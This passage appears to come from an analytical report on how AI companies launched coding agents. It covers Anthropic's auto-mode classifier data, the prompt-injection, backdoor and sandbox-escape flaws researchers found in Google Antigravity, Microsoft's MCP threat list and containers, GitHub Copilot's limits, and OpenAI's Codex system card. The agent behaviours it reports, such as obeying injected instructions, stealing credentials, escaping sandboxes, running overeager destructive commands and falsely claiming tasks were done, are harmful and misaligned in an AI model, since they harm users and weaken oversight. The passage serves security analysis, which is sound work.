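| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

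The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The table also suggests that these testers would have added almost nothing as a second check. They caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A working developer has good reason to reject a command that would delete an employer's database, but these testers had nothing to lose by approving one in a study environment and may have wanted to finish the task and get paid. Anthropic describes the participants as professional testers, and it is unclear how many write software for a living. However, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and the commands were meant to be obvious.

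Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is good evidence of approval fatigue, but testers were already approving 83% at the start, before the study's prompts could have tired them. They may have brought the habit from their ordinary work, failed to understand the commands, or not cared about a test environment. Only the first two explanations would apply fully to real projects, so the 13.6% refusal rate is probably too low for developers working on their own code. Those developers would still have to refuse several times as often to match the classifier on commands this obviously dangerous.

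The test may also have overstated how well auto mode works. The classifier checks for departures from what the user asked for, and a dangerous command swapped into an unrelated task is a clear departure. An overeager agent's action usually looks like part of the job. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands either side refused in the experiment.

Gusto, a payroll company, saw the classifier block something in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the blocks could equally be false alarms. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, as it did at launch, and its errors are independent, a session with 26 such actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block.

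### Other tests in August

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Unlike the testers, these users had real projects at stake. But they had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. The percentages also exclude unflagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than with manual approval, auto mode would look safer than it was.

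Two outside organisations tested deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the examples Apollo shared, and Apollo then tested the classifier again, including on attacks it had not shared. On the unshared attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Holding back some attacks was good practice because it showed that the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen.

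Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Even with permission checks off and no added safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so there were few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The effect of an automatic reviewer was clearer in the same test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own review mode. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

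### Habitual approval as the baseline

A default should suit the people who will use it, and many of them approve almost everything, so the average user is a fair baseline. If Anthropic had compared auto mode only with an ideal reviewer who reads every command, it might have kept a protection that does little in practice.

Still, Anthropic designed the prompts that its users grew tired of. Comparing auto mode with habitual approval shows that it improves on a failing system, but leaves open whether a better form of human review would work better still. Claude Code could show people only the few actions that the cautious first stage flags. In Anthropic's launch data, that stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. People who see far fewer prompts might read them more carefully. The 17% refusal rate among fresh testers is a reason to doubt this, but Anthropic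 published no test of combining the first stage with human review.

A classifier's mistakes can also affect many users at once. Claude Code users with the same settings have much the same classifier, so an attacker who finds something it reliably approves can use it on all of them. When developers review actions themselves, an attack that fools one may fail against the next, because they vary in what they notice.

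### A feature without a security guarantee

Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a researcher later reported a way around auto mode, and Anthropic responded that the feature is a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary. The flaw is therefore out of scope, which means that Anthropic's security model never promised to prevent it and Anthropic may decline to fix it. Other makers of coding agents have set similar limits on what their security models cover.

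The response is consistent with the August figures, because a classifier can block 89% of obviously dangerous commands and still fail against someone who sets out to defeat it. The figures still support the claim that auto mode prevents many accidents and some attacks, but a customer can't conclude from them that it will stop an attacker who keeps trying.

Anthropic had said part of this before. At launch it recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, and in its essay on containment it called the feature one layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". The threat model listed prompt injection among the risks that auto mode defends against, without specifying which attacks fell outside what Anthropic promised to stop, so a reader could reasonably have expected a successful bypass to count as a security flaw.

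The August announcement also omits the advice about isolation, though it includes advice that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The sandbox is documented as a separate control that works independently of auto mode. Subscribers whose sessions began defaulting to auto mode on 14 August therefore got the classifier, but not necessarily the isolation that Anthropic says should accompany it.

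In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. Its published data covers only Claude Code, whose users are mostly developers. People who can't read a shell command probably make even worse reviewers, which strengthens the case for a classifier. But they are also less able to notice its mistakes, and Anthropic recommends an absolute, always-on boundary for them in its essay on containment.

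## Google Antigravity as a public preview released with warnings

Google opened Antigravity, a code editor built around AI agents, to the public on 18 November 2025. Whereas Anthropic had started Claude in Chrome with 1,000 users, Google offered a free preview to anyone with a Windows, Mac or Linux computer, according to TechBriefly's *Google launches Antigravity for Gemini 3 Pro* (2025). Google relied partly on warnings to address the risk, and within a week researchers had published reports of several serious flaws.

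Antigravity's agents could edit files, run terminal commands and operate a browser, so an agent could write a new feature, start the application and test it in the browser. Google's launch post also presented a separate screen for running several agents on different projects at once. Developers who worked this way would not be watching most of what their agents did.

### Defaults and warnings at first launch

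At first launch, users chose among four levels of autonomy. Google recommended "Agent-assisted development", in which the agent decided whether a plan or command needed the user's approval. The same agent that might have read a hostile web page therefore judged whether its next command was safe. Claude Code's later auto mode gives that decision to a second model. Antigravity users could also require approval for every command outside a list they had drawn up, or let the agent run everything outside a list of forbidden commands.

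During setup, Antigravity displayed a warning about data exfiltration (sending private data to an outsider). When a user opened a project folder, it displayed a prompt about whether they trusted the folder's authors, and a second warning that the agent might take "unsafe actions based on the files' content" that could leak or destroy data.

Google built Antigravity on VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, which asks a similar question about trust. People who answer no in VS Code can still do most of their work. The AI security company Mindgard found that answering no in Antigravity left the agent permanently "loading", so people had to answer yes to use it (*Forced Descent*, 2025).

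### The first week

Mindgard found a flaw in Antigravity on 19 November, the day after the launch, and reported it to Google's bug bounty programme the same day. A malicious project could make the agent install a backdoor outside the project folder. The attacker's program would then run every time the user started Antigravity, whichever project was open, even after the user had uninstalled and reinstalled the editor. The attack worked at the most cautious of the four levels, with automatic commands switched off.

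Google confirmed on 20 November that it was investigating Mindgard's report. The next day it closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and sent Mindgard a link to a page of known issues. Mindgard replied that the flaw it had reported was not on the page, and Google reopened the report that day. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) says that another researcher, p1njc70r, had reported a way to leak data through images and was also told it was intended behaviour.

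By 25 November PromptArmor, a company that monitors the security of AI products, had published a report titled *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*. Text hidden in an online programming guide led Antigravity's agent to collect cloud credentials and private code and send them to an attacker. PromptArmor had accepted all the recommended settings during setup. The attack required Antigravity's browser feature, but PromptArmor found three other leaks that did not.

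Mindgard published its findings on 25 November, the same day that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published his in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. Rehberger described five weaknesses. An attacker could hide instructions in characters that users cannot see, make the agent run malicious programs, make it use any connected outside tool without the user's approval, and leak data in two ways.

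Together, the three reports show how little several of the launch settings protected users.

| Setting | Value at launch | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal commands | Agent decides when to ask | Injected text could make the agent run an attacker's program (Embrace The Red) |
| Connected outside tools | No approval step | Injected text could use any of them (Embrace The Red) |
| Files outside the project | No access | The agent could still change some of them (Mindgard) |
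| Private files that the project keeps out of version control | No access | The agent could still read them (PromptArmor) |
| Sites the browser agent may open | Listed sites only | The default list included a service where anyone can record incoming data (PromptArmor) |

The first two settings favoured convenience, though a careful user could change the first. The other three were restrictions that a user would have expected to work, but leaving them on their safe values gave less protection than the settings screen suggested.

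### Flaws that came with the licensed code

A few months before the launch, Google paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the code of Windsurf, another AI code editor. Rehberger describes Antigravity as basically the outcome of that deal. He had reported several flaws to Windsurf in May 2025 and published write-ups that August, so he checked Antigravity for them after the launch and found many, including both data leaks.

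Rehberger's write-ups had been public for about three months, though Google may not have received his private reports to Windsurf. Trying published attacks against newly licensed code is one of the easiest checks a company can make before release, and Rehberger quickly got one of the old leaks working again. He guessed that the launch had surprised Google's security team, but the team may equally have known about the flaws and been unable to delay the release. Either way, Google evidently did not require the flaws to be fixed before launch.

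The weakness to invisible instructions came from the Gemini models. Rehberger had first reported it when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, but Google had not addressed it in the models or their API, so products built on Gemini inherited it. A review limited to the editor's code could have missed the problem, although the editor's developers could have removed or displayed the hidden characters before passing text to the model.

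Antigravity also inherited VS Code's question about whether to trust a project. The question made sense in VS Code, which people could use without trusting the project. Google built Antigravity around an agent that needed that trust, so users no longer had a practical choice.

### What the known-issues page covered

Google began listing known issues after researchers started sending in reports on launch day, according to Rehberger. The known-issues page existed by 21 November, when Google sent Mindgard the link. It listed two issues. Content read by the agent could lead it to leak data, and could also lead it to run commands if the user had allowed automatic commands. Google asked researchers to report any case where such content led the agent to run commands with automatic commands switched off.

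Google was franker in the first entry than in either warning in the product. It wrote of the agent's access to private files, "While it is cautious in accessing sensitive files, there's no enforcement." That information would have been useful during setup to a developer with cloud credentials on the same machine.

Researchers could not earn a bounty for a flaw listed on the page, because Google rewards only the first report and counted the listed flaws as already known. Many bounty programmes exclude known flaws, and listing them can save everyone time, but the list has to be specific. On 25 November Google broadened the first entry, which had mentioned leaks through only one feature, to include "multiple vectors" and leaks "by other means". Mindgard compared screenshots from before and after, and complained that Google had not told it about the change.

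The new wording gave users more accurate information, since researchers had by then demonstrated several kinds of leak. It also meant that almost any data leak researchers found later could count as a known issue.

Mindgard argued that neither entry covered the flaw it reported, before or after the edit. It said the flaw was not prompt injection, because Antigravity treats a project's rules as trusted instructions. That argument is weak, because if a stranger wrote the project, the rules are a stranger's instructions in content that the agent reads. Mindgard's argument about the consequences is stronger. Neither entry mentioned a permanent backdoor, and the flaw worked with automatic commands switched off, the setting for which Google had asked for reports.

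The exclusion from rewards may also have affected when Google learned the details. PromptArmor did not report its findings privately before publishing them, because Google had indicated that it already knew about the risk of data theft. This left Google no time to prepare a fix before attackers could read about the flaw. On a strict reading of the known-issues page, Google might have treated PromptArmor's main attack as new, because the attack sent the data through the browser agent, which the page explicitly excluded. The page was easy to misread, and Willison understood it to include the browser agent.

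If Google had published the same two entries a day before launch, companies could have used them to decide whether to allow Antigravity on computers that hold credentials. Researchers would have known which reports Google wanted. Outsiders could have checked Google's statement to Mindgard that "we already know about this issue".

A list published after launch can still help people change their settings, but it can't show what the vendor knew at release. The warning during setup suggests that Google already knew about data leaks in general. If Google also knew that injected text could run commands, it launched without clearly warning users about that. If it learned this from outsiders during the first week, it was unfair to treat their reports as already known. Dated entries and a visible edit history would have resolved most of this uncertainty.

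### Whether a warning is enough

PromptArmor accused many AI companies of publishing disclaimers instead of fixing the underlying problems. A warning about data theft protects people only if they supervise the agent or keep it away from sensitive data. Antigravity's main attraction was running several agents in the background, and its recommended settings let each agent decide when to consult the user. PromptArmor considered it "extremely implausible" that people would check every action under those conditions. In *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues*, TechRadar likewise judged that warnings do not make up for agents running unsupervised.

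Google's decision to release Antigravity with warnings can reasonably be defended. Antigravity was a free preview, and developers who disliked the risk could easily use other coding tools. No vendor can promise to eliminate prompt injection, so even a well-built agent needs some warning.

That defence covers the risk that remains after a vendor has done the feasible work. Rehberger called the improvements needed for a secure default set-up "relatively simple bug fixes". Google could have made Antigravity ask for approval before using a connected tool, or taken a data-recording service off the list of permitted sites, without a research breakthrough. The people who could lose most may also never have seen the warning. If a developer at the online shop in the earlier example had accepted it, the shop's customers would have shared the risk without being asked.

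The warnings were also incomplete. The trust question mentioned leaked and lost data, but Mindgard and Rehberger had shown that an attacker could do worse by running programs on the user's computer. Even a user who read every file first would have missed instructions written in invisible characters. Outsiders gave more useful advice. Willison recommended giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a theft does limited damage. Rehberger told users to switch off automatic commands, disable dangerous connected tools and consider other editors until Google had fixed the flaws.

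Google responded by inviting outside researchers to report bugs and saying it would post updates publicly as it released fixes, according to Analytics Insight's *Google’s Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch*. Late on 25 November, it told Mindgard that the product team would "decide if a fix is required" and that the flaw seemed "not severe enough to qualify for a reward", though a panel had not yet considered the reward.

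Google stated on the known-issues page that the team was working on fixes, even though it had told two researchers that what they had found was intended behaviour. "Intended behavior" may just be the label the bounty programme uses to close reports it won't reward, but anyone who received that answer could reasonably have thought that Google planned to do nothing.

### The flaw in Secure Mode

By January 2026 Antigravity had a stricter setting, called Secure Mode or strict mode, that limited network access, prevented the agent from writing outside the project folder and ran commands in a sandbox. On 7 January the company Pillar Security reported a flaw that let injected text run an attacker's program despite these restrictions (Lisichkin, 2026, *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*). The attack worked even when the user had also switched off automatic command execution.

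Google handled Pillar's report much better than Mindgard's, fixing the flaw in about seven weeks, well before the details became public. It accepted the report on 24 January, marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February and awarded a bounty on 26 March. Pillar published its account on 20 April. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* (2026) dates the report one day earlier than Pillar does but otherwise agrees.

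Part of the explanation may be that Google had told users Secure Mode would contain the agent, so it could hardly call this flaw intended behaviour. The flaw was also a familiar one that ordinary programming could fix, because it came from a built-in Antigravity tool that did not check its input.

The sandbox failed to stop the attack because it covered terminal commands but not that built-in tool. In November, PromptArmor had found that the restriction on private files covered the built-in file reader but not terminal commands. Mindgard's attack didn't use terminal commands, so switching them to manual approval did not stop it. In all three cases, Google had restricted one way of doing something and left another open. Lisichkin recommends isolating whatever the agent runs instead of relying on checks of each tool's input. If the isolation covers the whole agent, an attacker can do much less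 damage through an overlooked tool.

### The sandbox and later permission settings

Google also offered a sandbox for terminal commands as a separate setting. According to its documentation, as quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, the sandbox was off by default and available only on Macs, with Linux support to follow. DeepakNess tried it and soon turned it off because it kept asking for a command to repair the ownership of a folder.

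Other users had trouble with the sandbox without choosing it directly. In the Google forum thread *[BUG] Windows*, people working on Linux machines found that ordinary commands failed because Antigravity was calling Apple's sandbox program, which those machines don't have. One user traced the fault to strict mode. Someone replied with news of a new version and asked users to report whether the problem persisted. Faults like these matter for security because the quickest fix for someone who needs to work is to turn the protection off.

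In May 2026 Google launched Antigravity 2.0, a standalone desktop app for working with agents (SiliconANGLE's *With expanded Antigravity platform, Google accelerates agent-native software development* (2026)). Version 2.1.1 followed on 22 June with further security fixes, according to a reply to Erick_Joseph in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*. In strict mode, the agent now had to ask before it opened certain sensitive folders, including one that holds editor settings. This is the right kind of protection against an attack like Mindgard's, but only for people who have turned strict mode on.

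In the version for Gemini Enterprise, administrators can set rules for which projects, websites and connected tools the agents may use, and can log prompts and responses (SecurityBrief Asia). This lets a company make these decisions centrally instead of relying on each developer to read and act on a warning.

Google added a permissions picker beside the message box on 12 October 2026, so users no longer had to look for the choice in a settings menu, according to Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026). On 9 November, six days after adding downloads to Antigravity's built-in browser, Google made the browser agent ask for approval before downloading a file. By December the sandbox was an established part of the app's permission controls, and *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026) covers the sandbox and permissions together.

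Also on 9 November, Google released Knowledge Work, a layout for people who know less about code and want help with tasks such as research and writing. It hides the terminal and code changes, but Copes notes that it runs the same agent. Like the non-developers who use Anthropic's other apps, these users depend more on the sandbox and default permissions than on warnings.

The fix for the Secure Mode flaw is well documented, but it is less clear whether Google fixed the flaws from November 2025. Mindgard last updated its article on 8 December 2025, when the latest entry in its timeline was Google's promise to evaluate the report. Later changes address some of the same risks. The sandbox limits what an injected command can do, and the extra confirmation in strict mode protects some settings from tampering. Neither shows that Google fixed the specific flaws that Mindgard, PromptArmor and Rehberger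 described. The November 2025 tests are also weak evidence that the flaws remain, because by December 2026 Google had reached version 2.35 and changed much of the product.

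## Microsoft and GitHub and the threat lists they published around agent previews

Microsoft published a list of threats to a Windows feature in May 2025, before releasing the feature, whereas Google listed Antigravity's known issues only after researchers had begun to report them. Also in May, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, opened a preview of its Copilot coding agent with strict limits. In November it published a full account of the threats those limits were meant to address.

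### Eight threats to MCP in Windows

The unreleased feature was Windows support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools. A small program called an MCP server offers an agent tools for tasks such as searching files or changing a setting. Microsoft's post *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (19 May 2025) explains that prompt injection in a simple chat app might leak stored data, but with MCP it could let an outsider run programs on the user's computer.

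Microsoft listed eight threats:

- Prompt injection through documents or on-screen text.
- Weak authentication, because the standard's login rules were new and partly optional.
- Leaked credentials, when an agent runs with all of the user's privileges.
- Tool poisoning, in which an unvetted or badly made server exposes dangerous functions.
- A lack of containment, so that one compromised agent can affect the whole system.
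- Servers that developers write quickly, with little security review.
- A public registry of servers that spreads malware.
- Command injection, in which a server fails to check its input and runs an attacker's command.

Most of these are ordinary software problems. The last is the same kind of mistake that Pillar Security later found in Antigravity.

Microsoft planned four controls. A Windows proxy would carry all traffic between agents and servers, check permissions and keep a log. Users would approve each pairing of an agent and a tool. An official registry would list only servers that met a security baseline. Windows would isolate servers to limit the damage if one were compromised.

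Toolmakers would have to meet five requirements to list a server in the registry. They would have to sign their code and give each package a verifiable identity, so that Windows could establish who made a server and block it later. They would also have to declare the privileges the server needed. They could not change a tool's definition while the server was running, which would prevent them from getting a harmless tool approved and then changing what it did. Finally, the server's interfaces would have to undergo security testing, though Microsoft did not specify who would do the testing or what counted as a pass.

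An attacker can still use a well-made server that meets all five requirements. In one of Microsoft's later examples, an agent builds a website from files on the user's computer. If one of those files contains hostile instructions, the agent might publish private information on the site, using a signed tool that the user has approved. Isolation limits how far such an attack can spread, but the agent still has to read the files and publish something to do its job. Microsoft listed this risk first but did not specify which forms of it Windows would leave unsolved, which a complete threat model would include.

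The first preview was only for developers whose computers were in Windows' developer mode. Microsoft warned that some protections might not yet be enforced, and promised to enforce them before broad availability. This promise is more useful than Anthropic's aim of getting attack rates "much closer to zero", because outsiders can test whether Windows blocks an unsigned server. They would still need other evidence to judge whether the protections stop attacks.

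### From the plan to the previews

In October 2025 Microsoft announced Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls through a user's apps to organise files or send emails. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft promised that the agent would be off by default. It would have its own Windows account and work on a separate desktop called an agent workspace.

Microsoft also wrote that the workspace relies on "recognized security boundaries that Microsoft will defend" under its usual policy for fixing security flaws. A researcher who finds a way out of the workspace can therefore expect Microsoft to treat the escape as a security flaw. Anthropic made no such commitment for Claude Code's auto mode, and Google closed early security reports about Antigravity as intended behaviour.

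In mid-November, Copilot Actions began to reach Windows Insiders, who test unfinished versions of Windows. On 18 November, Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced the public preview of MCP support, including servers for managing files and changing system settings. Microsoft now called servers in its registry "agent connectors".

In May, Microsoft had said that all MCP traffic would pass through the Windows proxy, but in its November post it promised this only for connectors in the registry. The new entry criteria covered signing, identity, declared capabilities and containment, but did not mention fixed tool definitions or security testing, the two May requirements that deal most directly with what a tool does. Microsoft had warned in May that the requirements might change, and it may still apply these two through its technical documentation.

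Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a support page updated as the preview developed, describes what testers got. Only an administrator could turn the features on, but doing so turned them on for everyone who used the computer. At first, agents could read and write in six folders, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop, and the only way to limit this was to turn the whole setting off. That fits poorly with Microsoft's October principle that an agent gets only what the user explicitly permits, since many people keep almost all their important files in those folders.

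By 5 December, newer preview builds prompted users for consent before an agent opened the six folders and let them choose a different rule for each agent. Microsoft had promised in October to add finer controls before broad release, and it added this one while the features were still in preview.

| Promised | What Microsoft released, and when | Off by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer preview of MCP support (May 2025) | Public preview, announced November 2025 | Yes |
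| A registry limited to servers that meet a security baseline (May 2025) | Part of the same preview, with revised criteria | Yes |
| Isolation of MCP servers (May 2025) | In preview builds by 5 December 2025 | The feature was off, but isolation was the default once someone turned it on |
| Copilot Actions in an agent workspace (October 2025) | Gradual release to Windows Insiders, November 2025 | Yes |
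| Finer controls before broad release (October 2025) | Folder permissions for each agent, in preview builds by 5 December 2025 | The feature was off, and Windows asked for consent once it was on |
| Containers that developers can build into their agents (June 2026) | General availability, October 2026 | Developers choose whether to use them |

The early support page drew attention for its blunt advice to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications", which Windows Central quoted in *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users*. The December version recommends that users read the page and understand those implications. It also warns that hidden instructions could lead to data theft or malware. However, its list of known issues covers computers that won't go to sleep, a misleading shutdown message and leftover user profiles, whereas Google's list for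 Antigravity included security problems.

According to Microsoft's technical documentation, servers in the registry run in a contained session by default and can reach only approved resources. The page with this description and Microsoft's overview of MCP on Windows both carry a notice that the product may change substantially before its commercial release. Security researchers at Origin found that Microsoft had explained how to register a server, but that how Windows checks agents, manages consent and enforces access was "largely undocumented". They reverse-engineered the registry program to find out, and described the database in which Windows stores users' consent decisions.

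### Containers outside the agent's control

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer writes a policy listing the files and network addresses an agent may use, and Windows enforces it while the agent runs. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot had already adopted MXC to restrict code that the model generates. Microsoft acknowledged that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, and it planned stronger isolation, based on small virtual machines, for riskier work.

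The company made MXC generally available in October. Its announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, argues that "an agent cannot be its own security authority", and gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent needs to read the live server's configuration to understand how the site runs. It might then decide that changing the configuration is the quickest solution, and break the site by doing so. Under an MXC policy, Windows would block the change whatever the agent decided.

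The protection is only as good as the policy, and it covers only agents whose developers use it. It also became generally available before some of the tools for managing it. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported that companies would "soon" be able to control the containers through Intune, Microsoft's system for managing work computers. Until then, companies that wanted the same limits on every employee's machine had to apply them another way.

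### What the public can see of Microsoft's internal review

Since 2004, Microsoft has required its product teams to follow the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which includes threat modelling at the design stage. A team draws how data moves through the planned product and marks the trust boundaries. At each boundary, the team asks what an attacker could do, such as pose as someone else, alter data or gain extra privileges. It chooses a defence against each threat and later checks that the defence works. In a final security review, reviewers decide whether the product has met the requirements or has an acceptable reason for an exception.

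Microsoft publishes its guidance on the SDL and a free tool for drawing threat models, but it doesn't normally publish a product's finished threat model or the exceptions it granted. The eight MCP threats are probably a summary of a longer internal analysis. Customers can't tell from the public material whether Microsoft considered the automatic access to six folders and accepted the risk, or overlooked it.

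In June 2024, Microsoft postponed Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves snapshots of the screen, days before its planned release. Outside researchers had shown how easily other programs could read the saved data, a basic weakness that Microsoft's mandatory internal process had not caught. Microsoft released Recall to Windows Insiders that November as an optional feature with encrypted snapshots.

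### The Copilot coding agent's limits at launch

GitHub's Copilot coding agent runs on GitHub's infrastructure, much as the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex runs on OpenAI's. If the developer at the online shop assigned the discount-code bug to Copilot, the agent would start a virtual machine, copy the repository and put its changes in a draft pull request. An attacker who hijacked the agent could not directly reach the files on the developer's laptop, but could still try to steal the shop's code or add harmful code to it.

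GitHub's launch post described four default restrictions. One was that the agent could add changes only to branches it had created. Branches are separate copies of the code, so a mistake stayed out of the main version until a person merged it. According to GitHub's documentation from the preview period, Copilot could not approve or merge its own pull requests.

The person who asked Copilot for a change could not approve it either. Many companies require a second developer to review every change, and without this restriction someone could have Copilot write the code and then approve it as the second developer. The restriction helps only in projects that require a second reviewer. In a one-person project, the developer who assigned the task may be the only one who looks at the result.

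Automated workflows, such as tests or the steps that publish a new version, could not run on Copilot's changes until a person approved the run. GitHub wanted to let people check the code first and to protect the systems that build and publish software. Those systems often hold valuable credentials, which hostile code in a pull request could try to steal as soon as the tests started. The restriction guards against the delayed attack that Liu and colleagues described if the person who approves the run has read the code.

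A firewall limited the agent to a list of trusted internet addresses. The launch post gave no specific reason, but GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025), published that July, explained that the limit protects data and reduces security risks. The same update let customers add addresses, drop GitHub's recommended list or turn the firewall off. When the firewall blocked a request, Copilot added a warning to the pull request, so reviewers could see that the agent had tried to reach an unexpected site.

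GitHub also limited what a hijacked agent could access. TechTarget's *New GitHub Copilot agent edges into DevOps* reported that the agent's access tokens worked only for the repository it was assigned to. The documentation adds that Copilot responded only to people allowed to change the code, so a stranger could not redirect it by commenting on its work.

These limits apply to finished work, whereas Claude Code's permission prompts interrupt the user throughout a task. A developer might review one Copilot pull request instead of responding to dozens of Claude Code approval prompts. That should reduce approval fatigue, though people may skim a long pull request.

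The preview first opened to customers on Copilot's Enterprise and Pro+ plans, who had to enable the agent in each repository. Enterprise administrators also had to allow it. GitHub set no security condition for widening access in its launch post. It extended the preview to the Pro plan on 26 June (GitHub, 2025), and by 15 July every paid plan included it.

### The fuller account in November

On 25 November 2025, about six months after the preview began, GitHub published its threat model for the coding agent and its other hosted agents. *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible* (GitHub, 2025) lists three risks and six rules for dealing with them. Outsiders can use the post to judge part of the strict threat model that GitHub later mentioned to Lazzaro.

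| Risk | GitHub's main defences | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | A firewall, no automatic access to build credentials or to files outside the repository, and a token that expires with the session | Traffic to MCP servers bypasses the firewall |
| Unclear responsibility | Records name both the user who started the task and Copilot | The user may have assigned a request that a stranger wrote |
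| Prompt injection | GitHub tries to remove hidden text, and Copilot ignores comments from people who can't change the code | Hostile instructions in plain sight |

The rule on hidden text addresses invisible instructions, a weakness Rehberger reported in Antigravity the same day. On GitHub, a stranger could put them in a bug report that looks normal to the maintainer who assigns it to Copilot. GitHub tries to remove invisible characters before the text reaches the agent, and shows users which files the agent used.

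The filter may miss some tricks. ZenML's *Agentic Security Principles for AI-Powered Development Tools* (2025) pointed out that GitHub said only that it would "attempt to remove" hidden content, and that text encoding offers many ways to disguise words. An attacker may not even need to hide the text. Only trusted users can assign work to Copilot, but the shop's customer could write a long bug report with one harmful sentence near the end, and a busy maintainer could assign it without reading that far.

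The MCP exemption is a bigger gap. GitHub let MCP traffic bypass the firewall "to balance security and usability", because the agent is much less useful if it can't reach the tools a customer has connected. But one of those tools might send messages or write to a shared database, and an attacker could use it, through injected instructions, to carry data out. Data left through a permitted connection in much the same way in the Cowork leak. In Copilot Chat, GitHub's conversational assistant, users have to approve each use of an MCP tool. Frequent approval requests would defeat the purpose of the coding agent, which is to work in the background.

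Another rule was that no agent could make an irreversible change without a person's involvement. GitHub handles this well for code, because a developer can reject a bad pull request. But the theft of a password can't be undone, and human review of the pull request may come too late to prevent it. Protection against data theft therefore depends on the firewall and on limiting what the agent can see.

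The delay did less harm than Google's late list of known issues, because GitHub's restrictions were on from the first day and the launch post and documentation had described most of them. Still, some customers could have used the fuller account earlier. The launch post promoted MCP connections and the limit on which internet addresses Copilot could reach, but didn't mention that the limit didn't apply to MCP. A company deciding in July whether to connect Copilot to its customer database would have wanted to know that. GitHub's post also contains no test results, so evidence of how well the rules work has to come from outsiders, some of whom later included Copilot in their tests.

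### A threat model before general availability

GitHub published a threat model earlier for its next product of this kind, Agentic Workflows. The product runs coding agents automatically inside GitHub Actions, the service that runs a project's tests and releases, so the agents can correct documentation or write new tests overnight. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) described the threat model in March, and the product was generally available by November.

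This threat model is also more demanding. GitHub's *Security Architecture* assumes that an attacker may take over a component, such as the container an agent runs in, and make it do anything its privileges allow. The designers therefore have to limit what a hijacked agent can do. They used several layers of protection so that if one fails, another can contain the damage.

By default, the agent in a GitHub agentic workflow can only read, and a separate job with its own narrow permissions makes any changes. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), this protection does not cover workflows that give the agent direct permission to write or that add custom jobs. A customer who does either can lose the separation the design depends on, even though the product is working as GitHub intended.

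## OpenAI's Codex, from a launch system card to restricted access

GitHub's threat model for Copilot mostly concerns outsiders who try to hijack the agent. When OpenAI launched its coding agent, Codex, in May 2025, it also listed the user as a possible attacker. A model that writes good code can also find flaws in other people's software and write programs that exploit them. A sandbox does little to prevent this misuse, because the user can copy the finished program out of it. As its models improved, OpenAI also began limiting what they would do depending on who was using them.

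### The launch system card

Codex began as a research preview that ran on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI ran each task in a separate container, a closed workspace with a copy of the user's repository. The container had internet access while it copied the code and installed libraries, but lost it before the agent started. Early testers included Cisco and the self-driving company Kodiak. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Codex Agent Codes, Fixes Bugs, and Writes Tests for ‘Legitimate Tasks’* lists four paid ChatGPT plans with access during the preview.

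OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), dated 16 May, named four risks and reported tests for three of them.

| Risk | Main controls | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for malicious software | Training to refuse, no internet access, monitoring | Refused 97% of synthetic requests and 98% of a set chosen by OpenAI's policy experts |
| Prompt injection | No internet access, no access to the user's computer, training | Ignored 98% of attacks |
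| A coding mistake | The same isolation, plus a record of changes and commands for the user to check | None reported |
| A false claim to have finished a task | Training, plus the same record | Admitted failure in 85% of test cases, up from 15% before training |

OpenAI did not state how many injection attacks it tried. The examples it gave were mild, such as telling Codex to abandon its task or to print "HACKED!" as its answer, so the 98% figure is weak evidence of how Codex would fare against a determined attacker.

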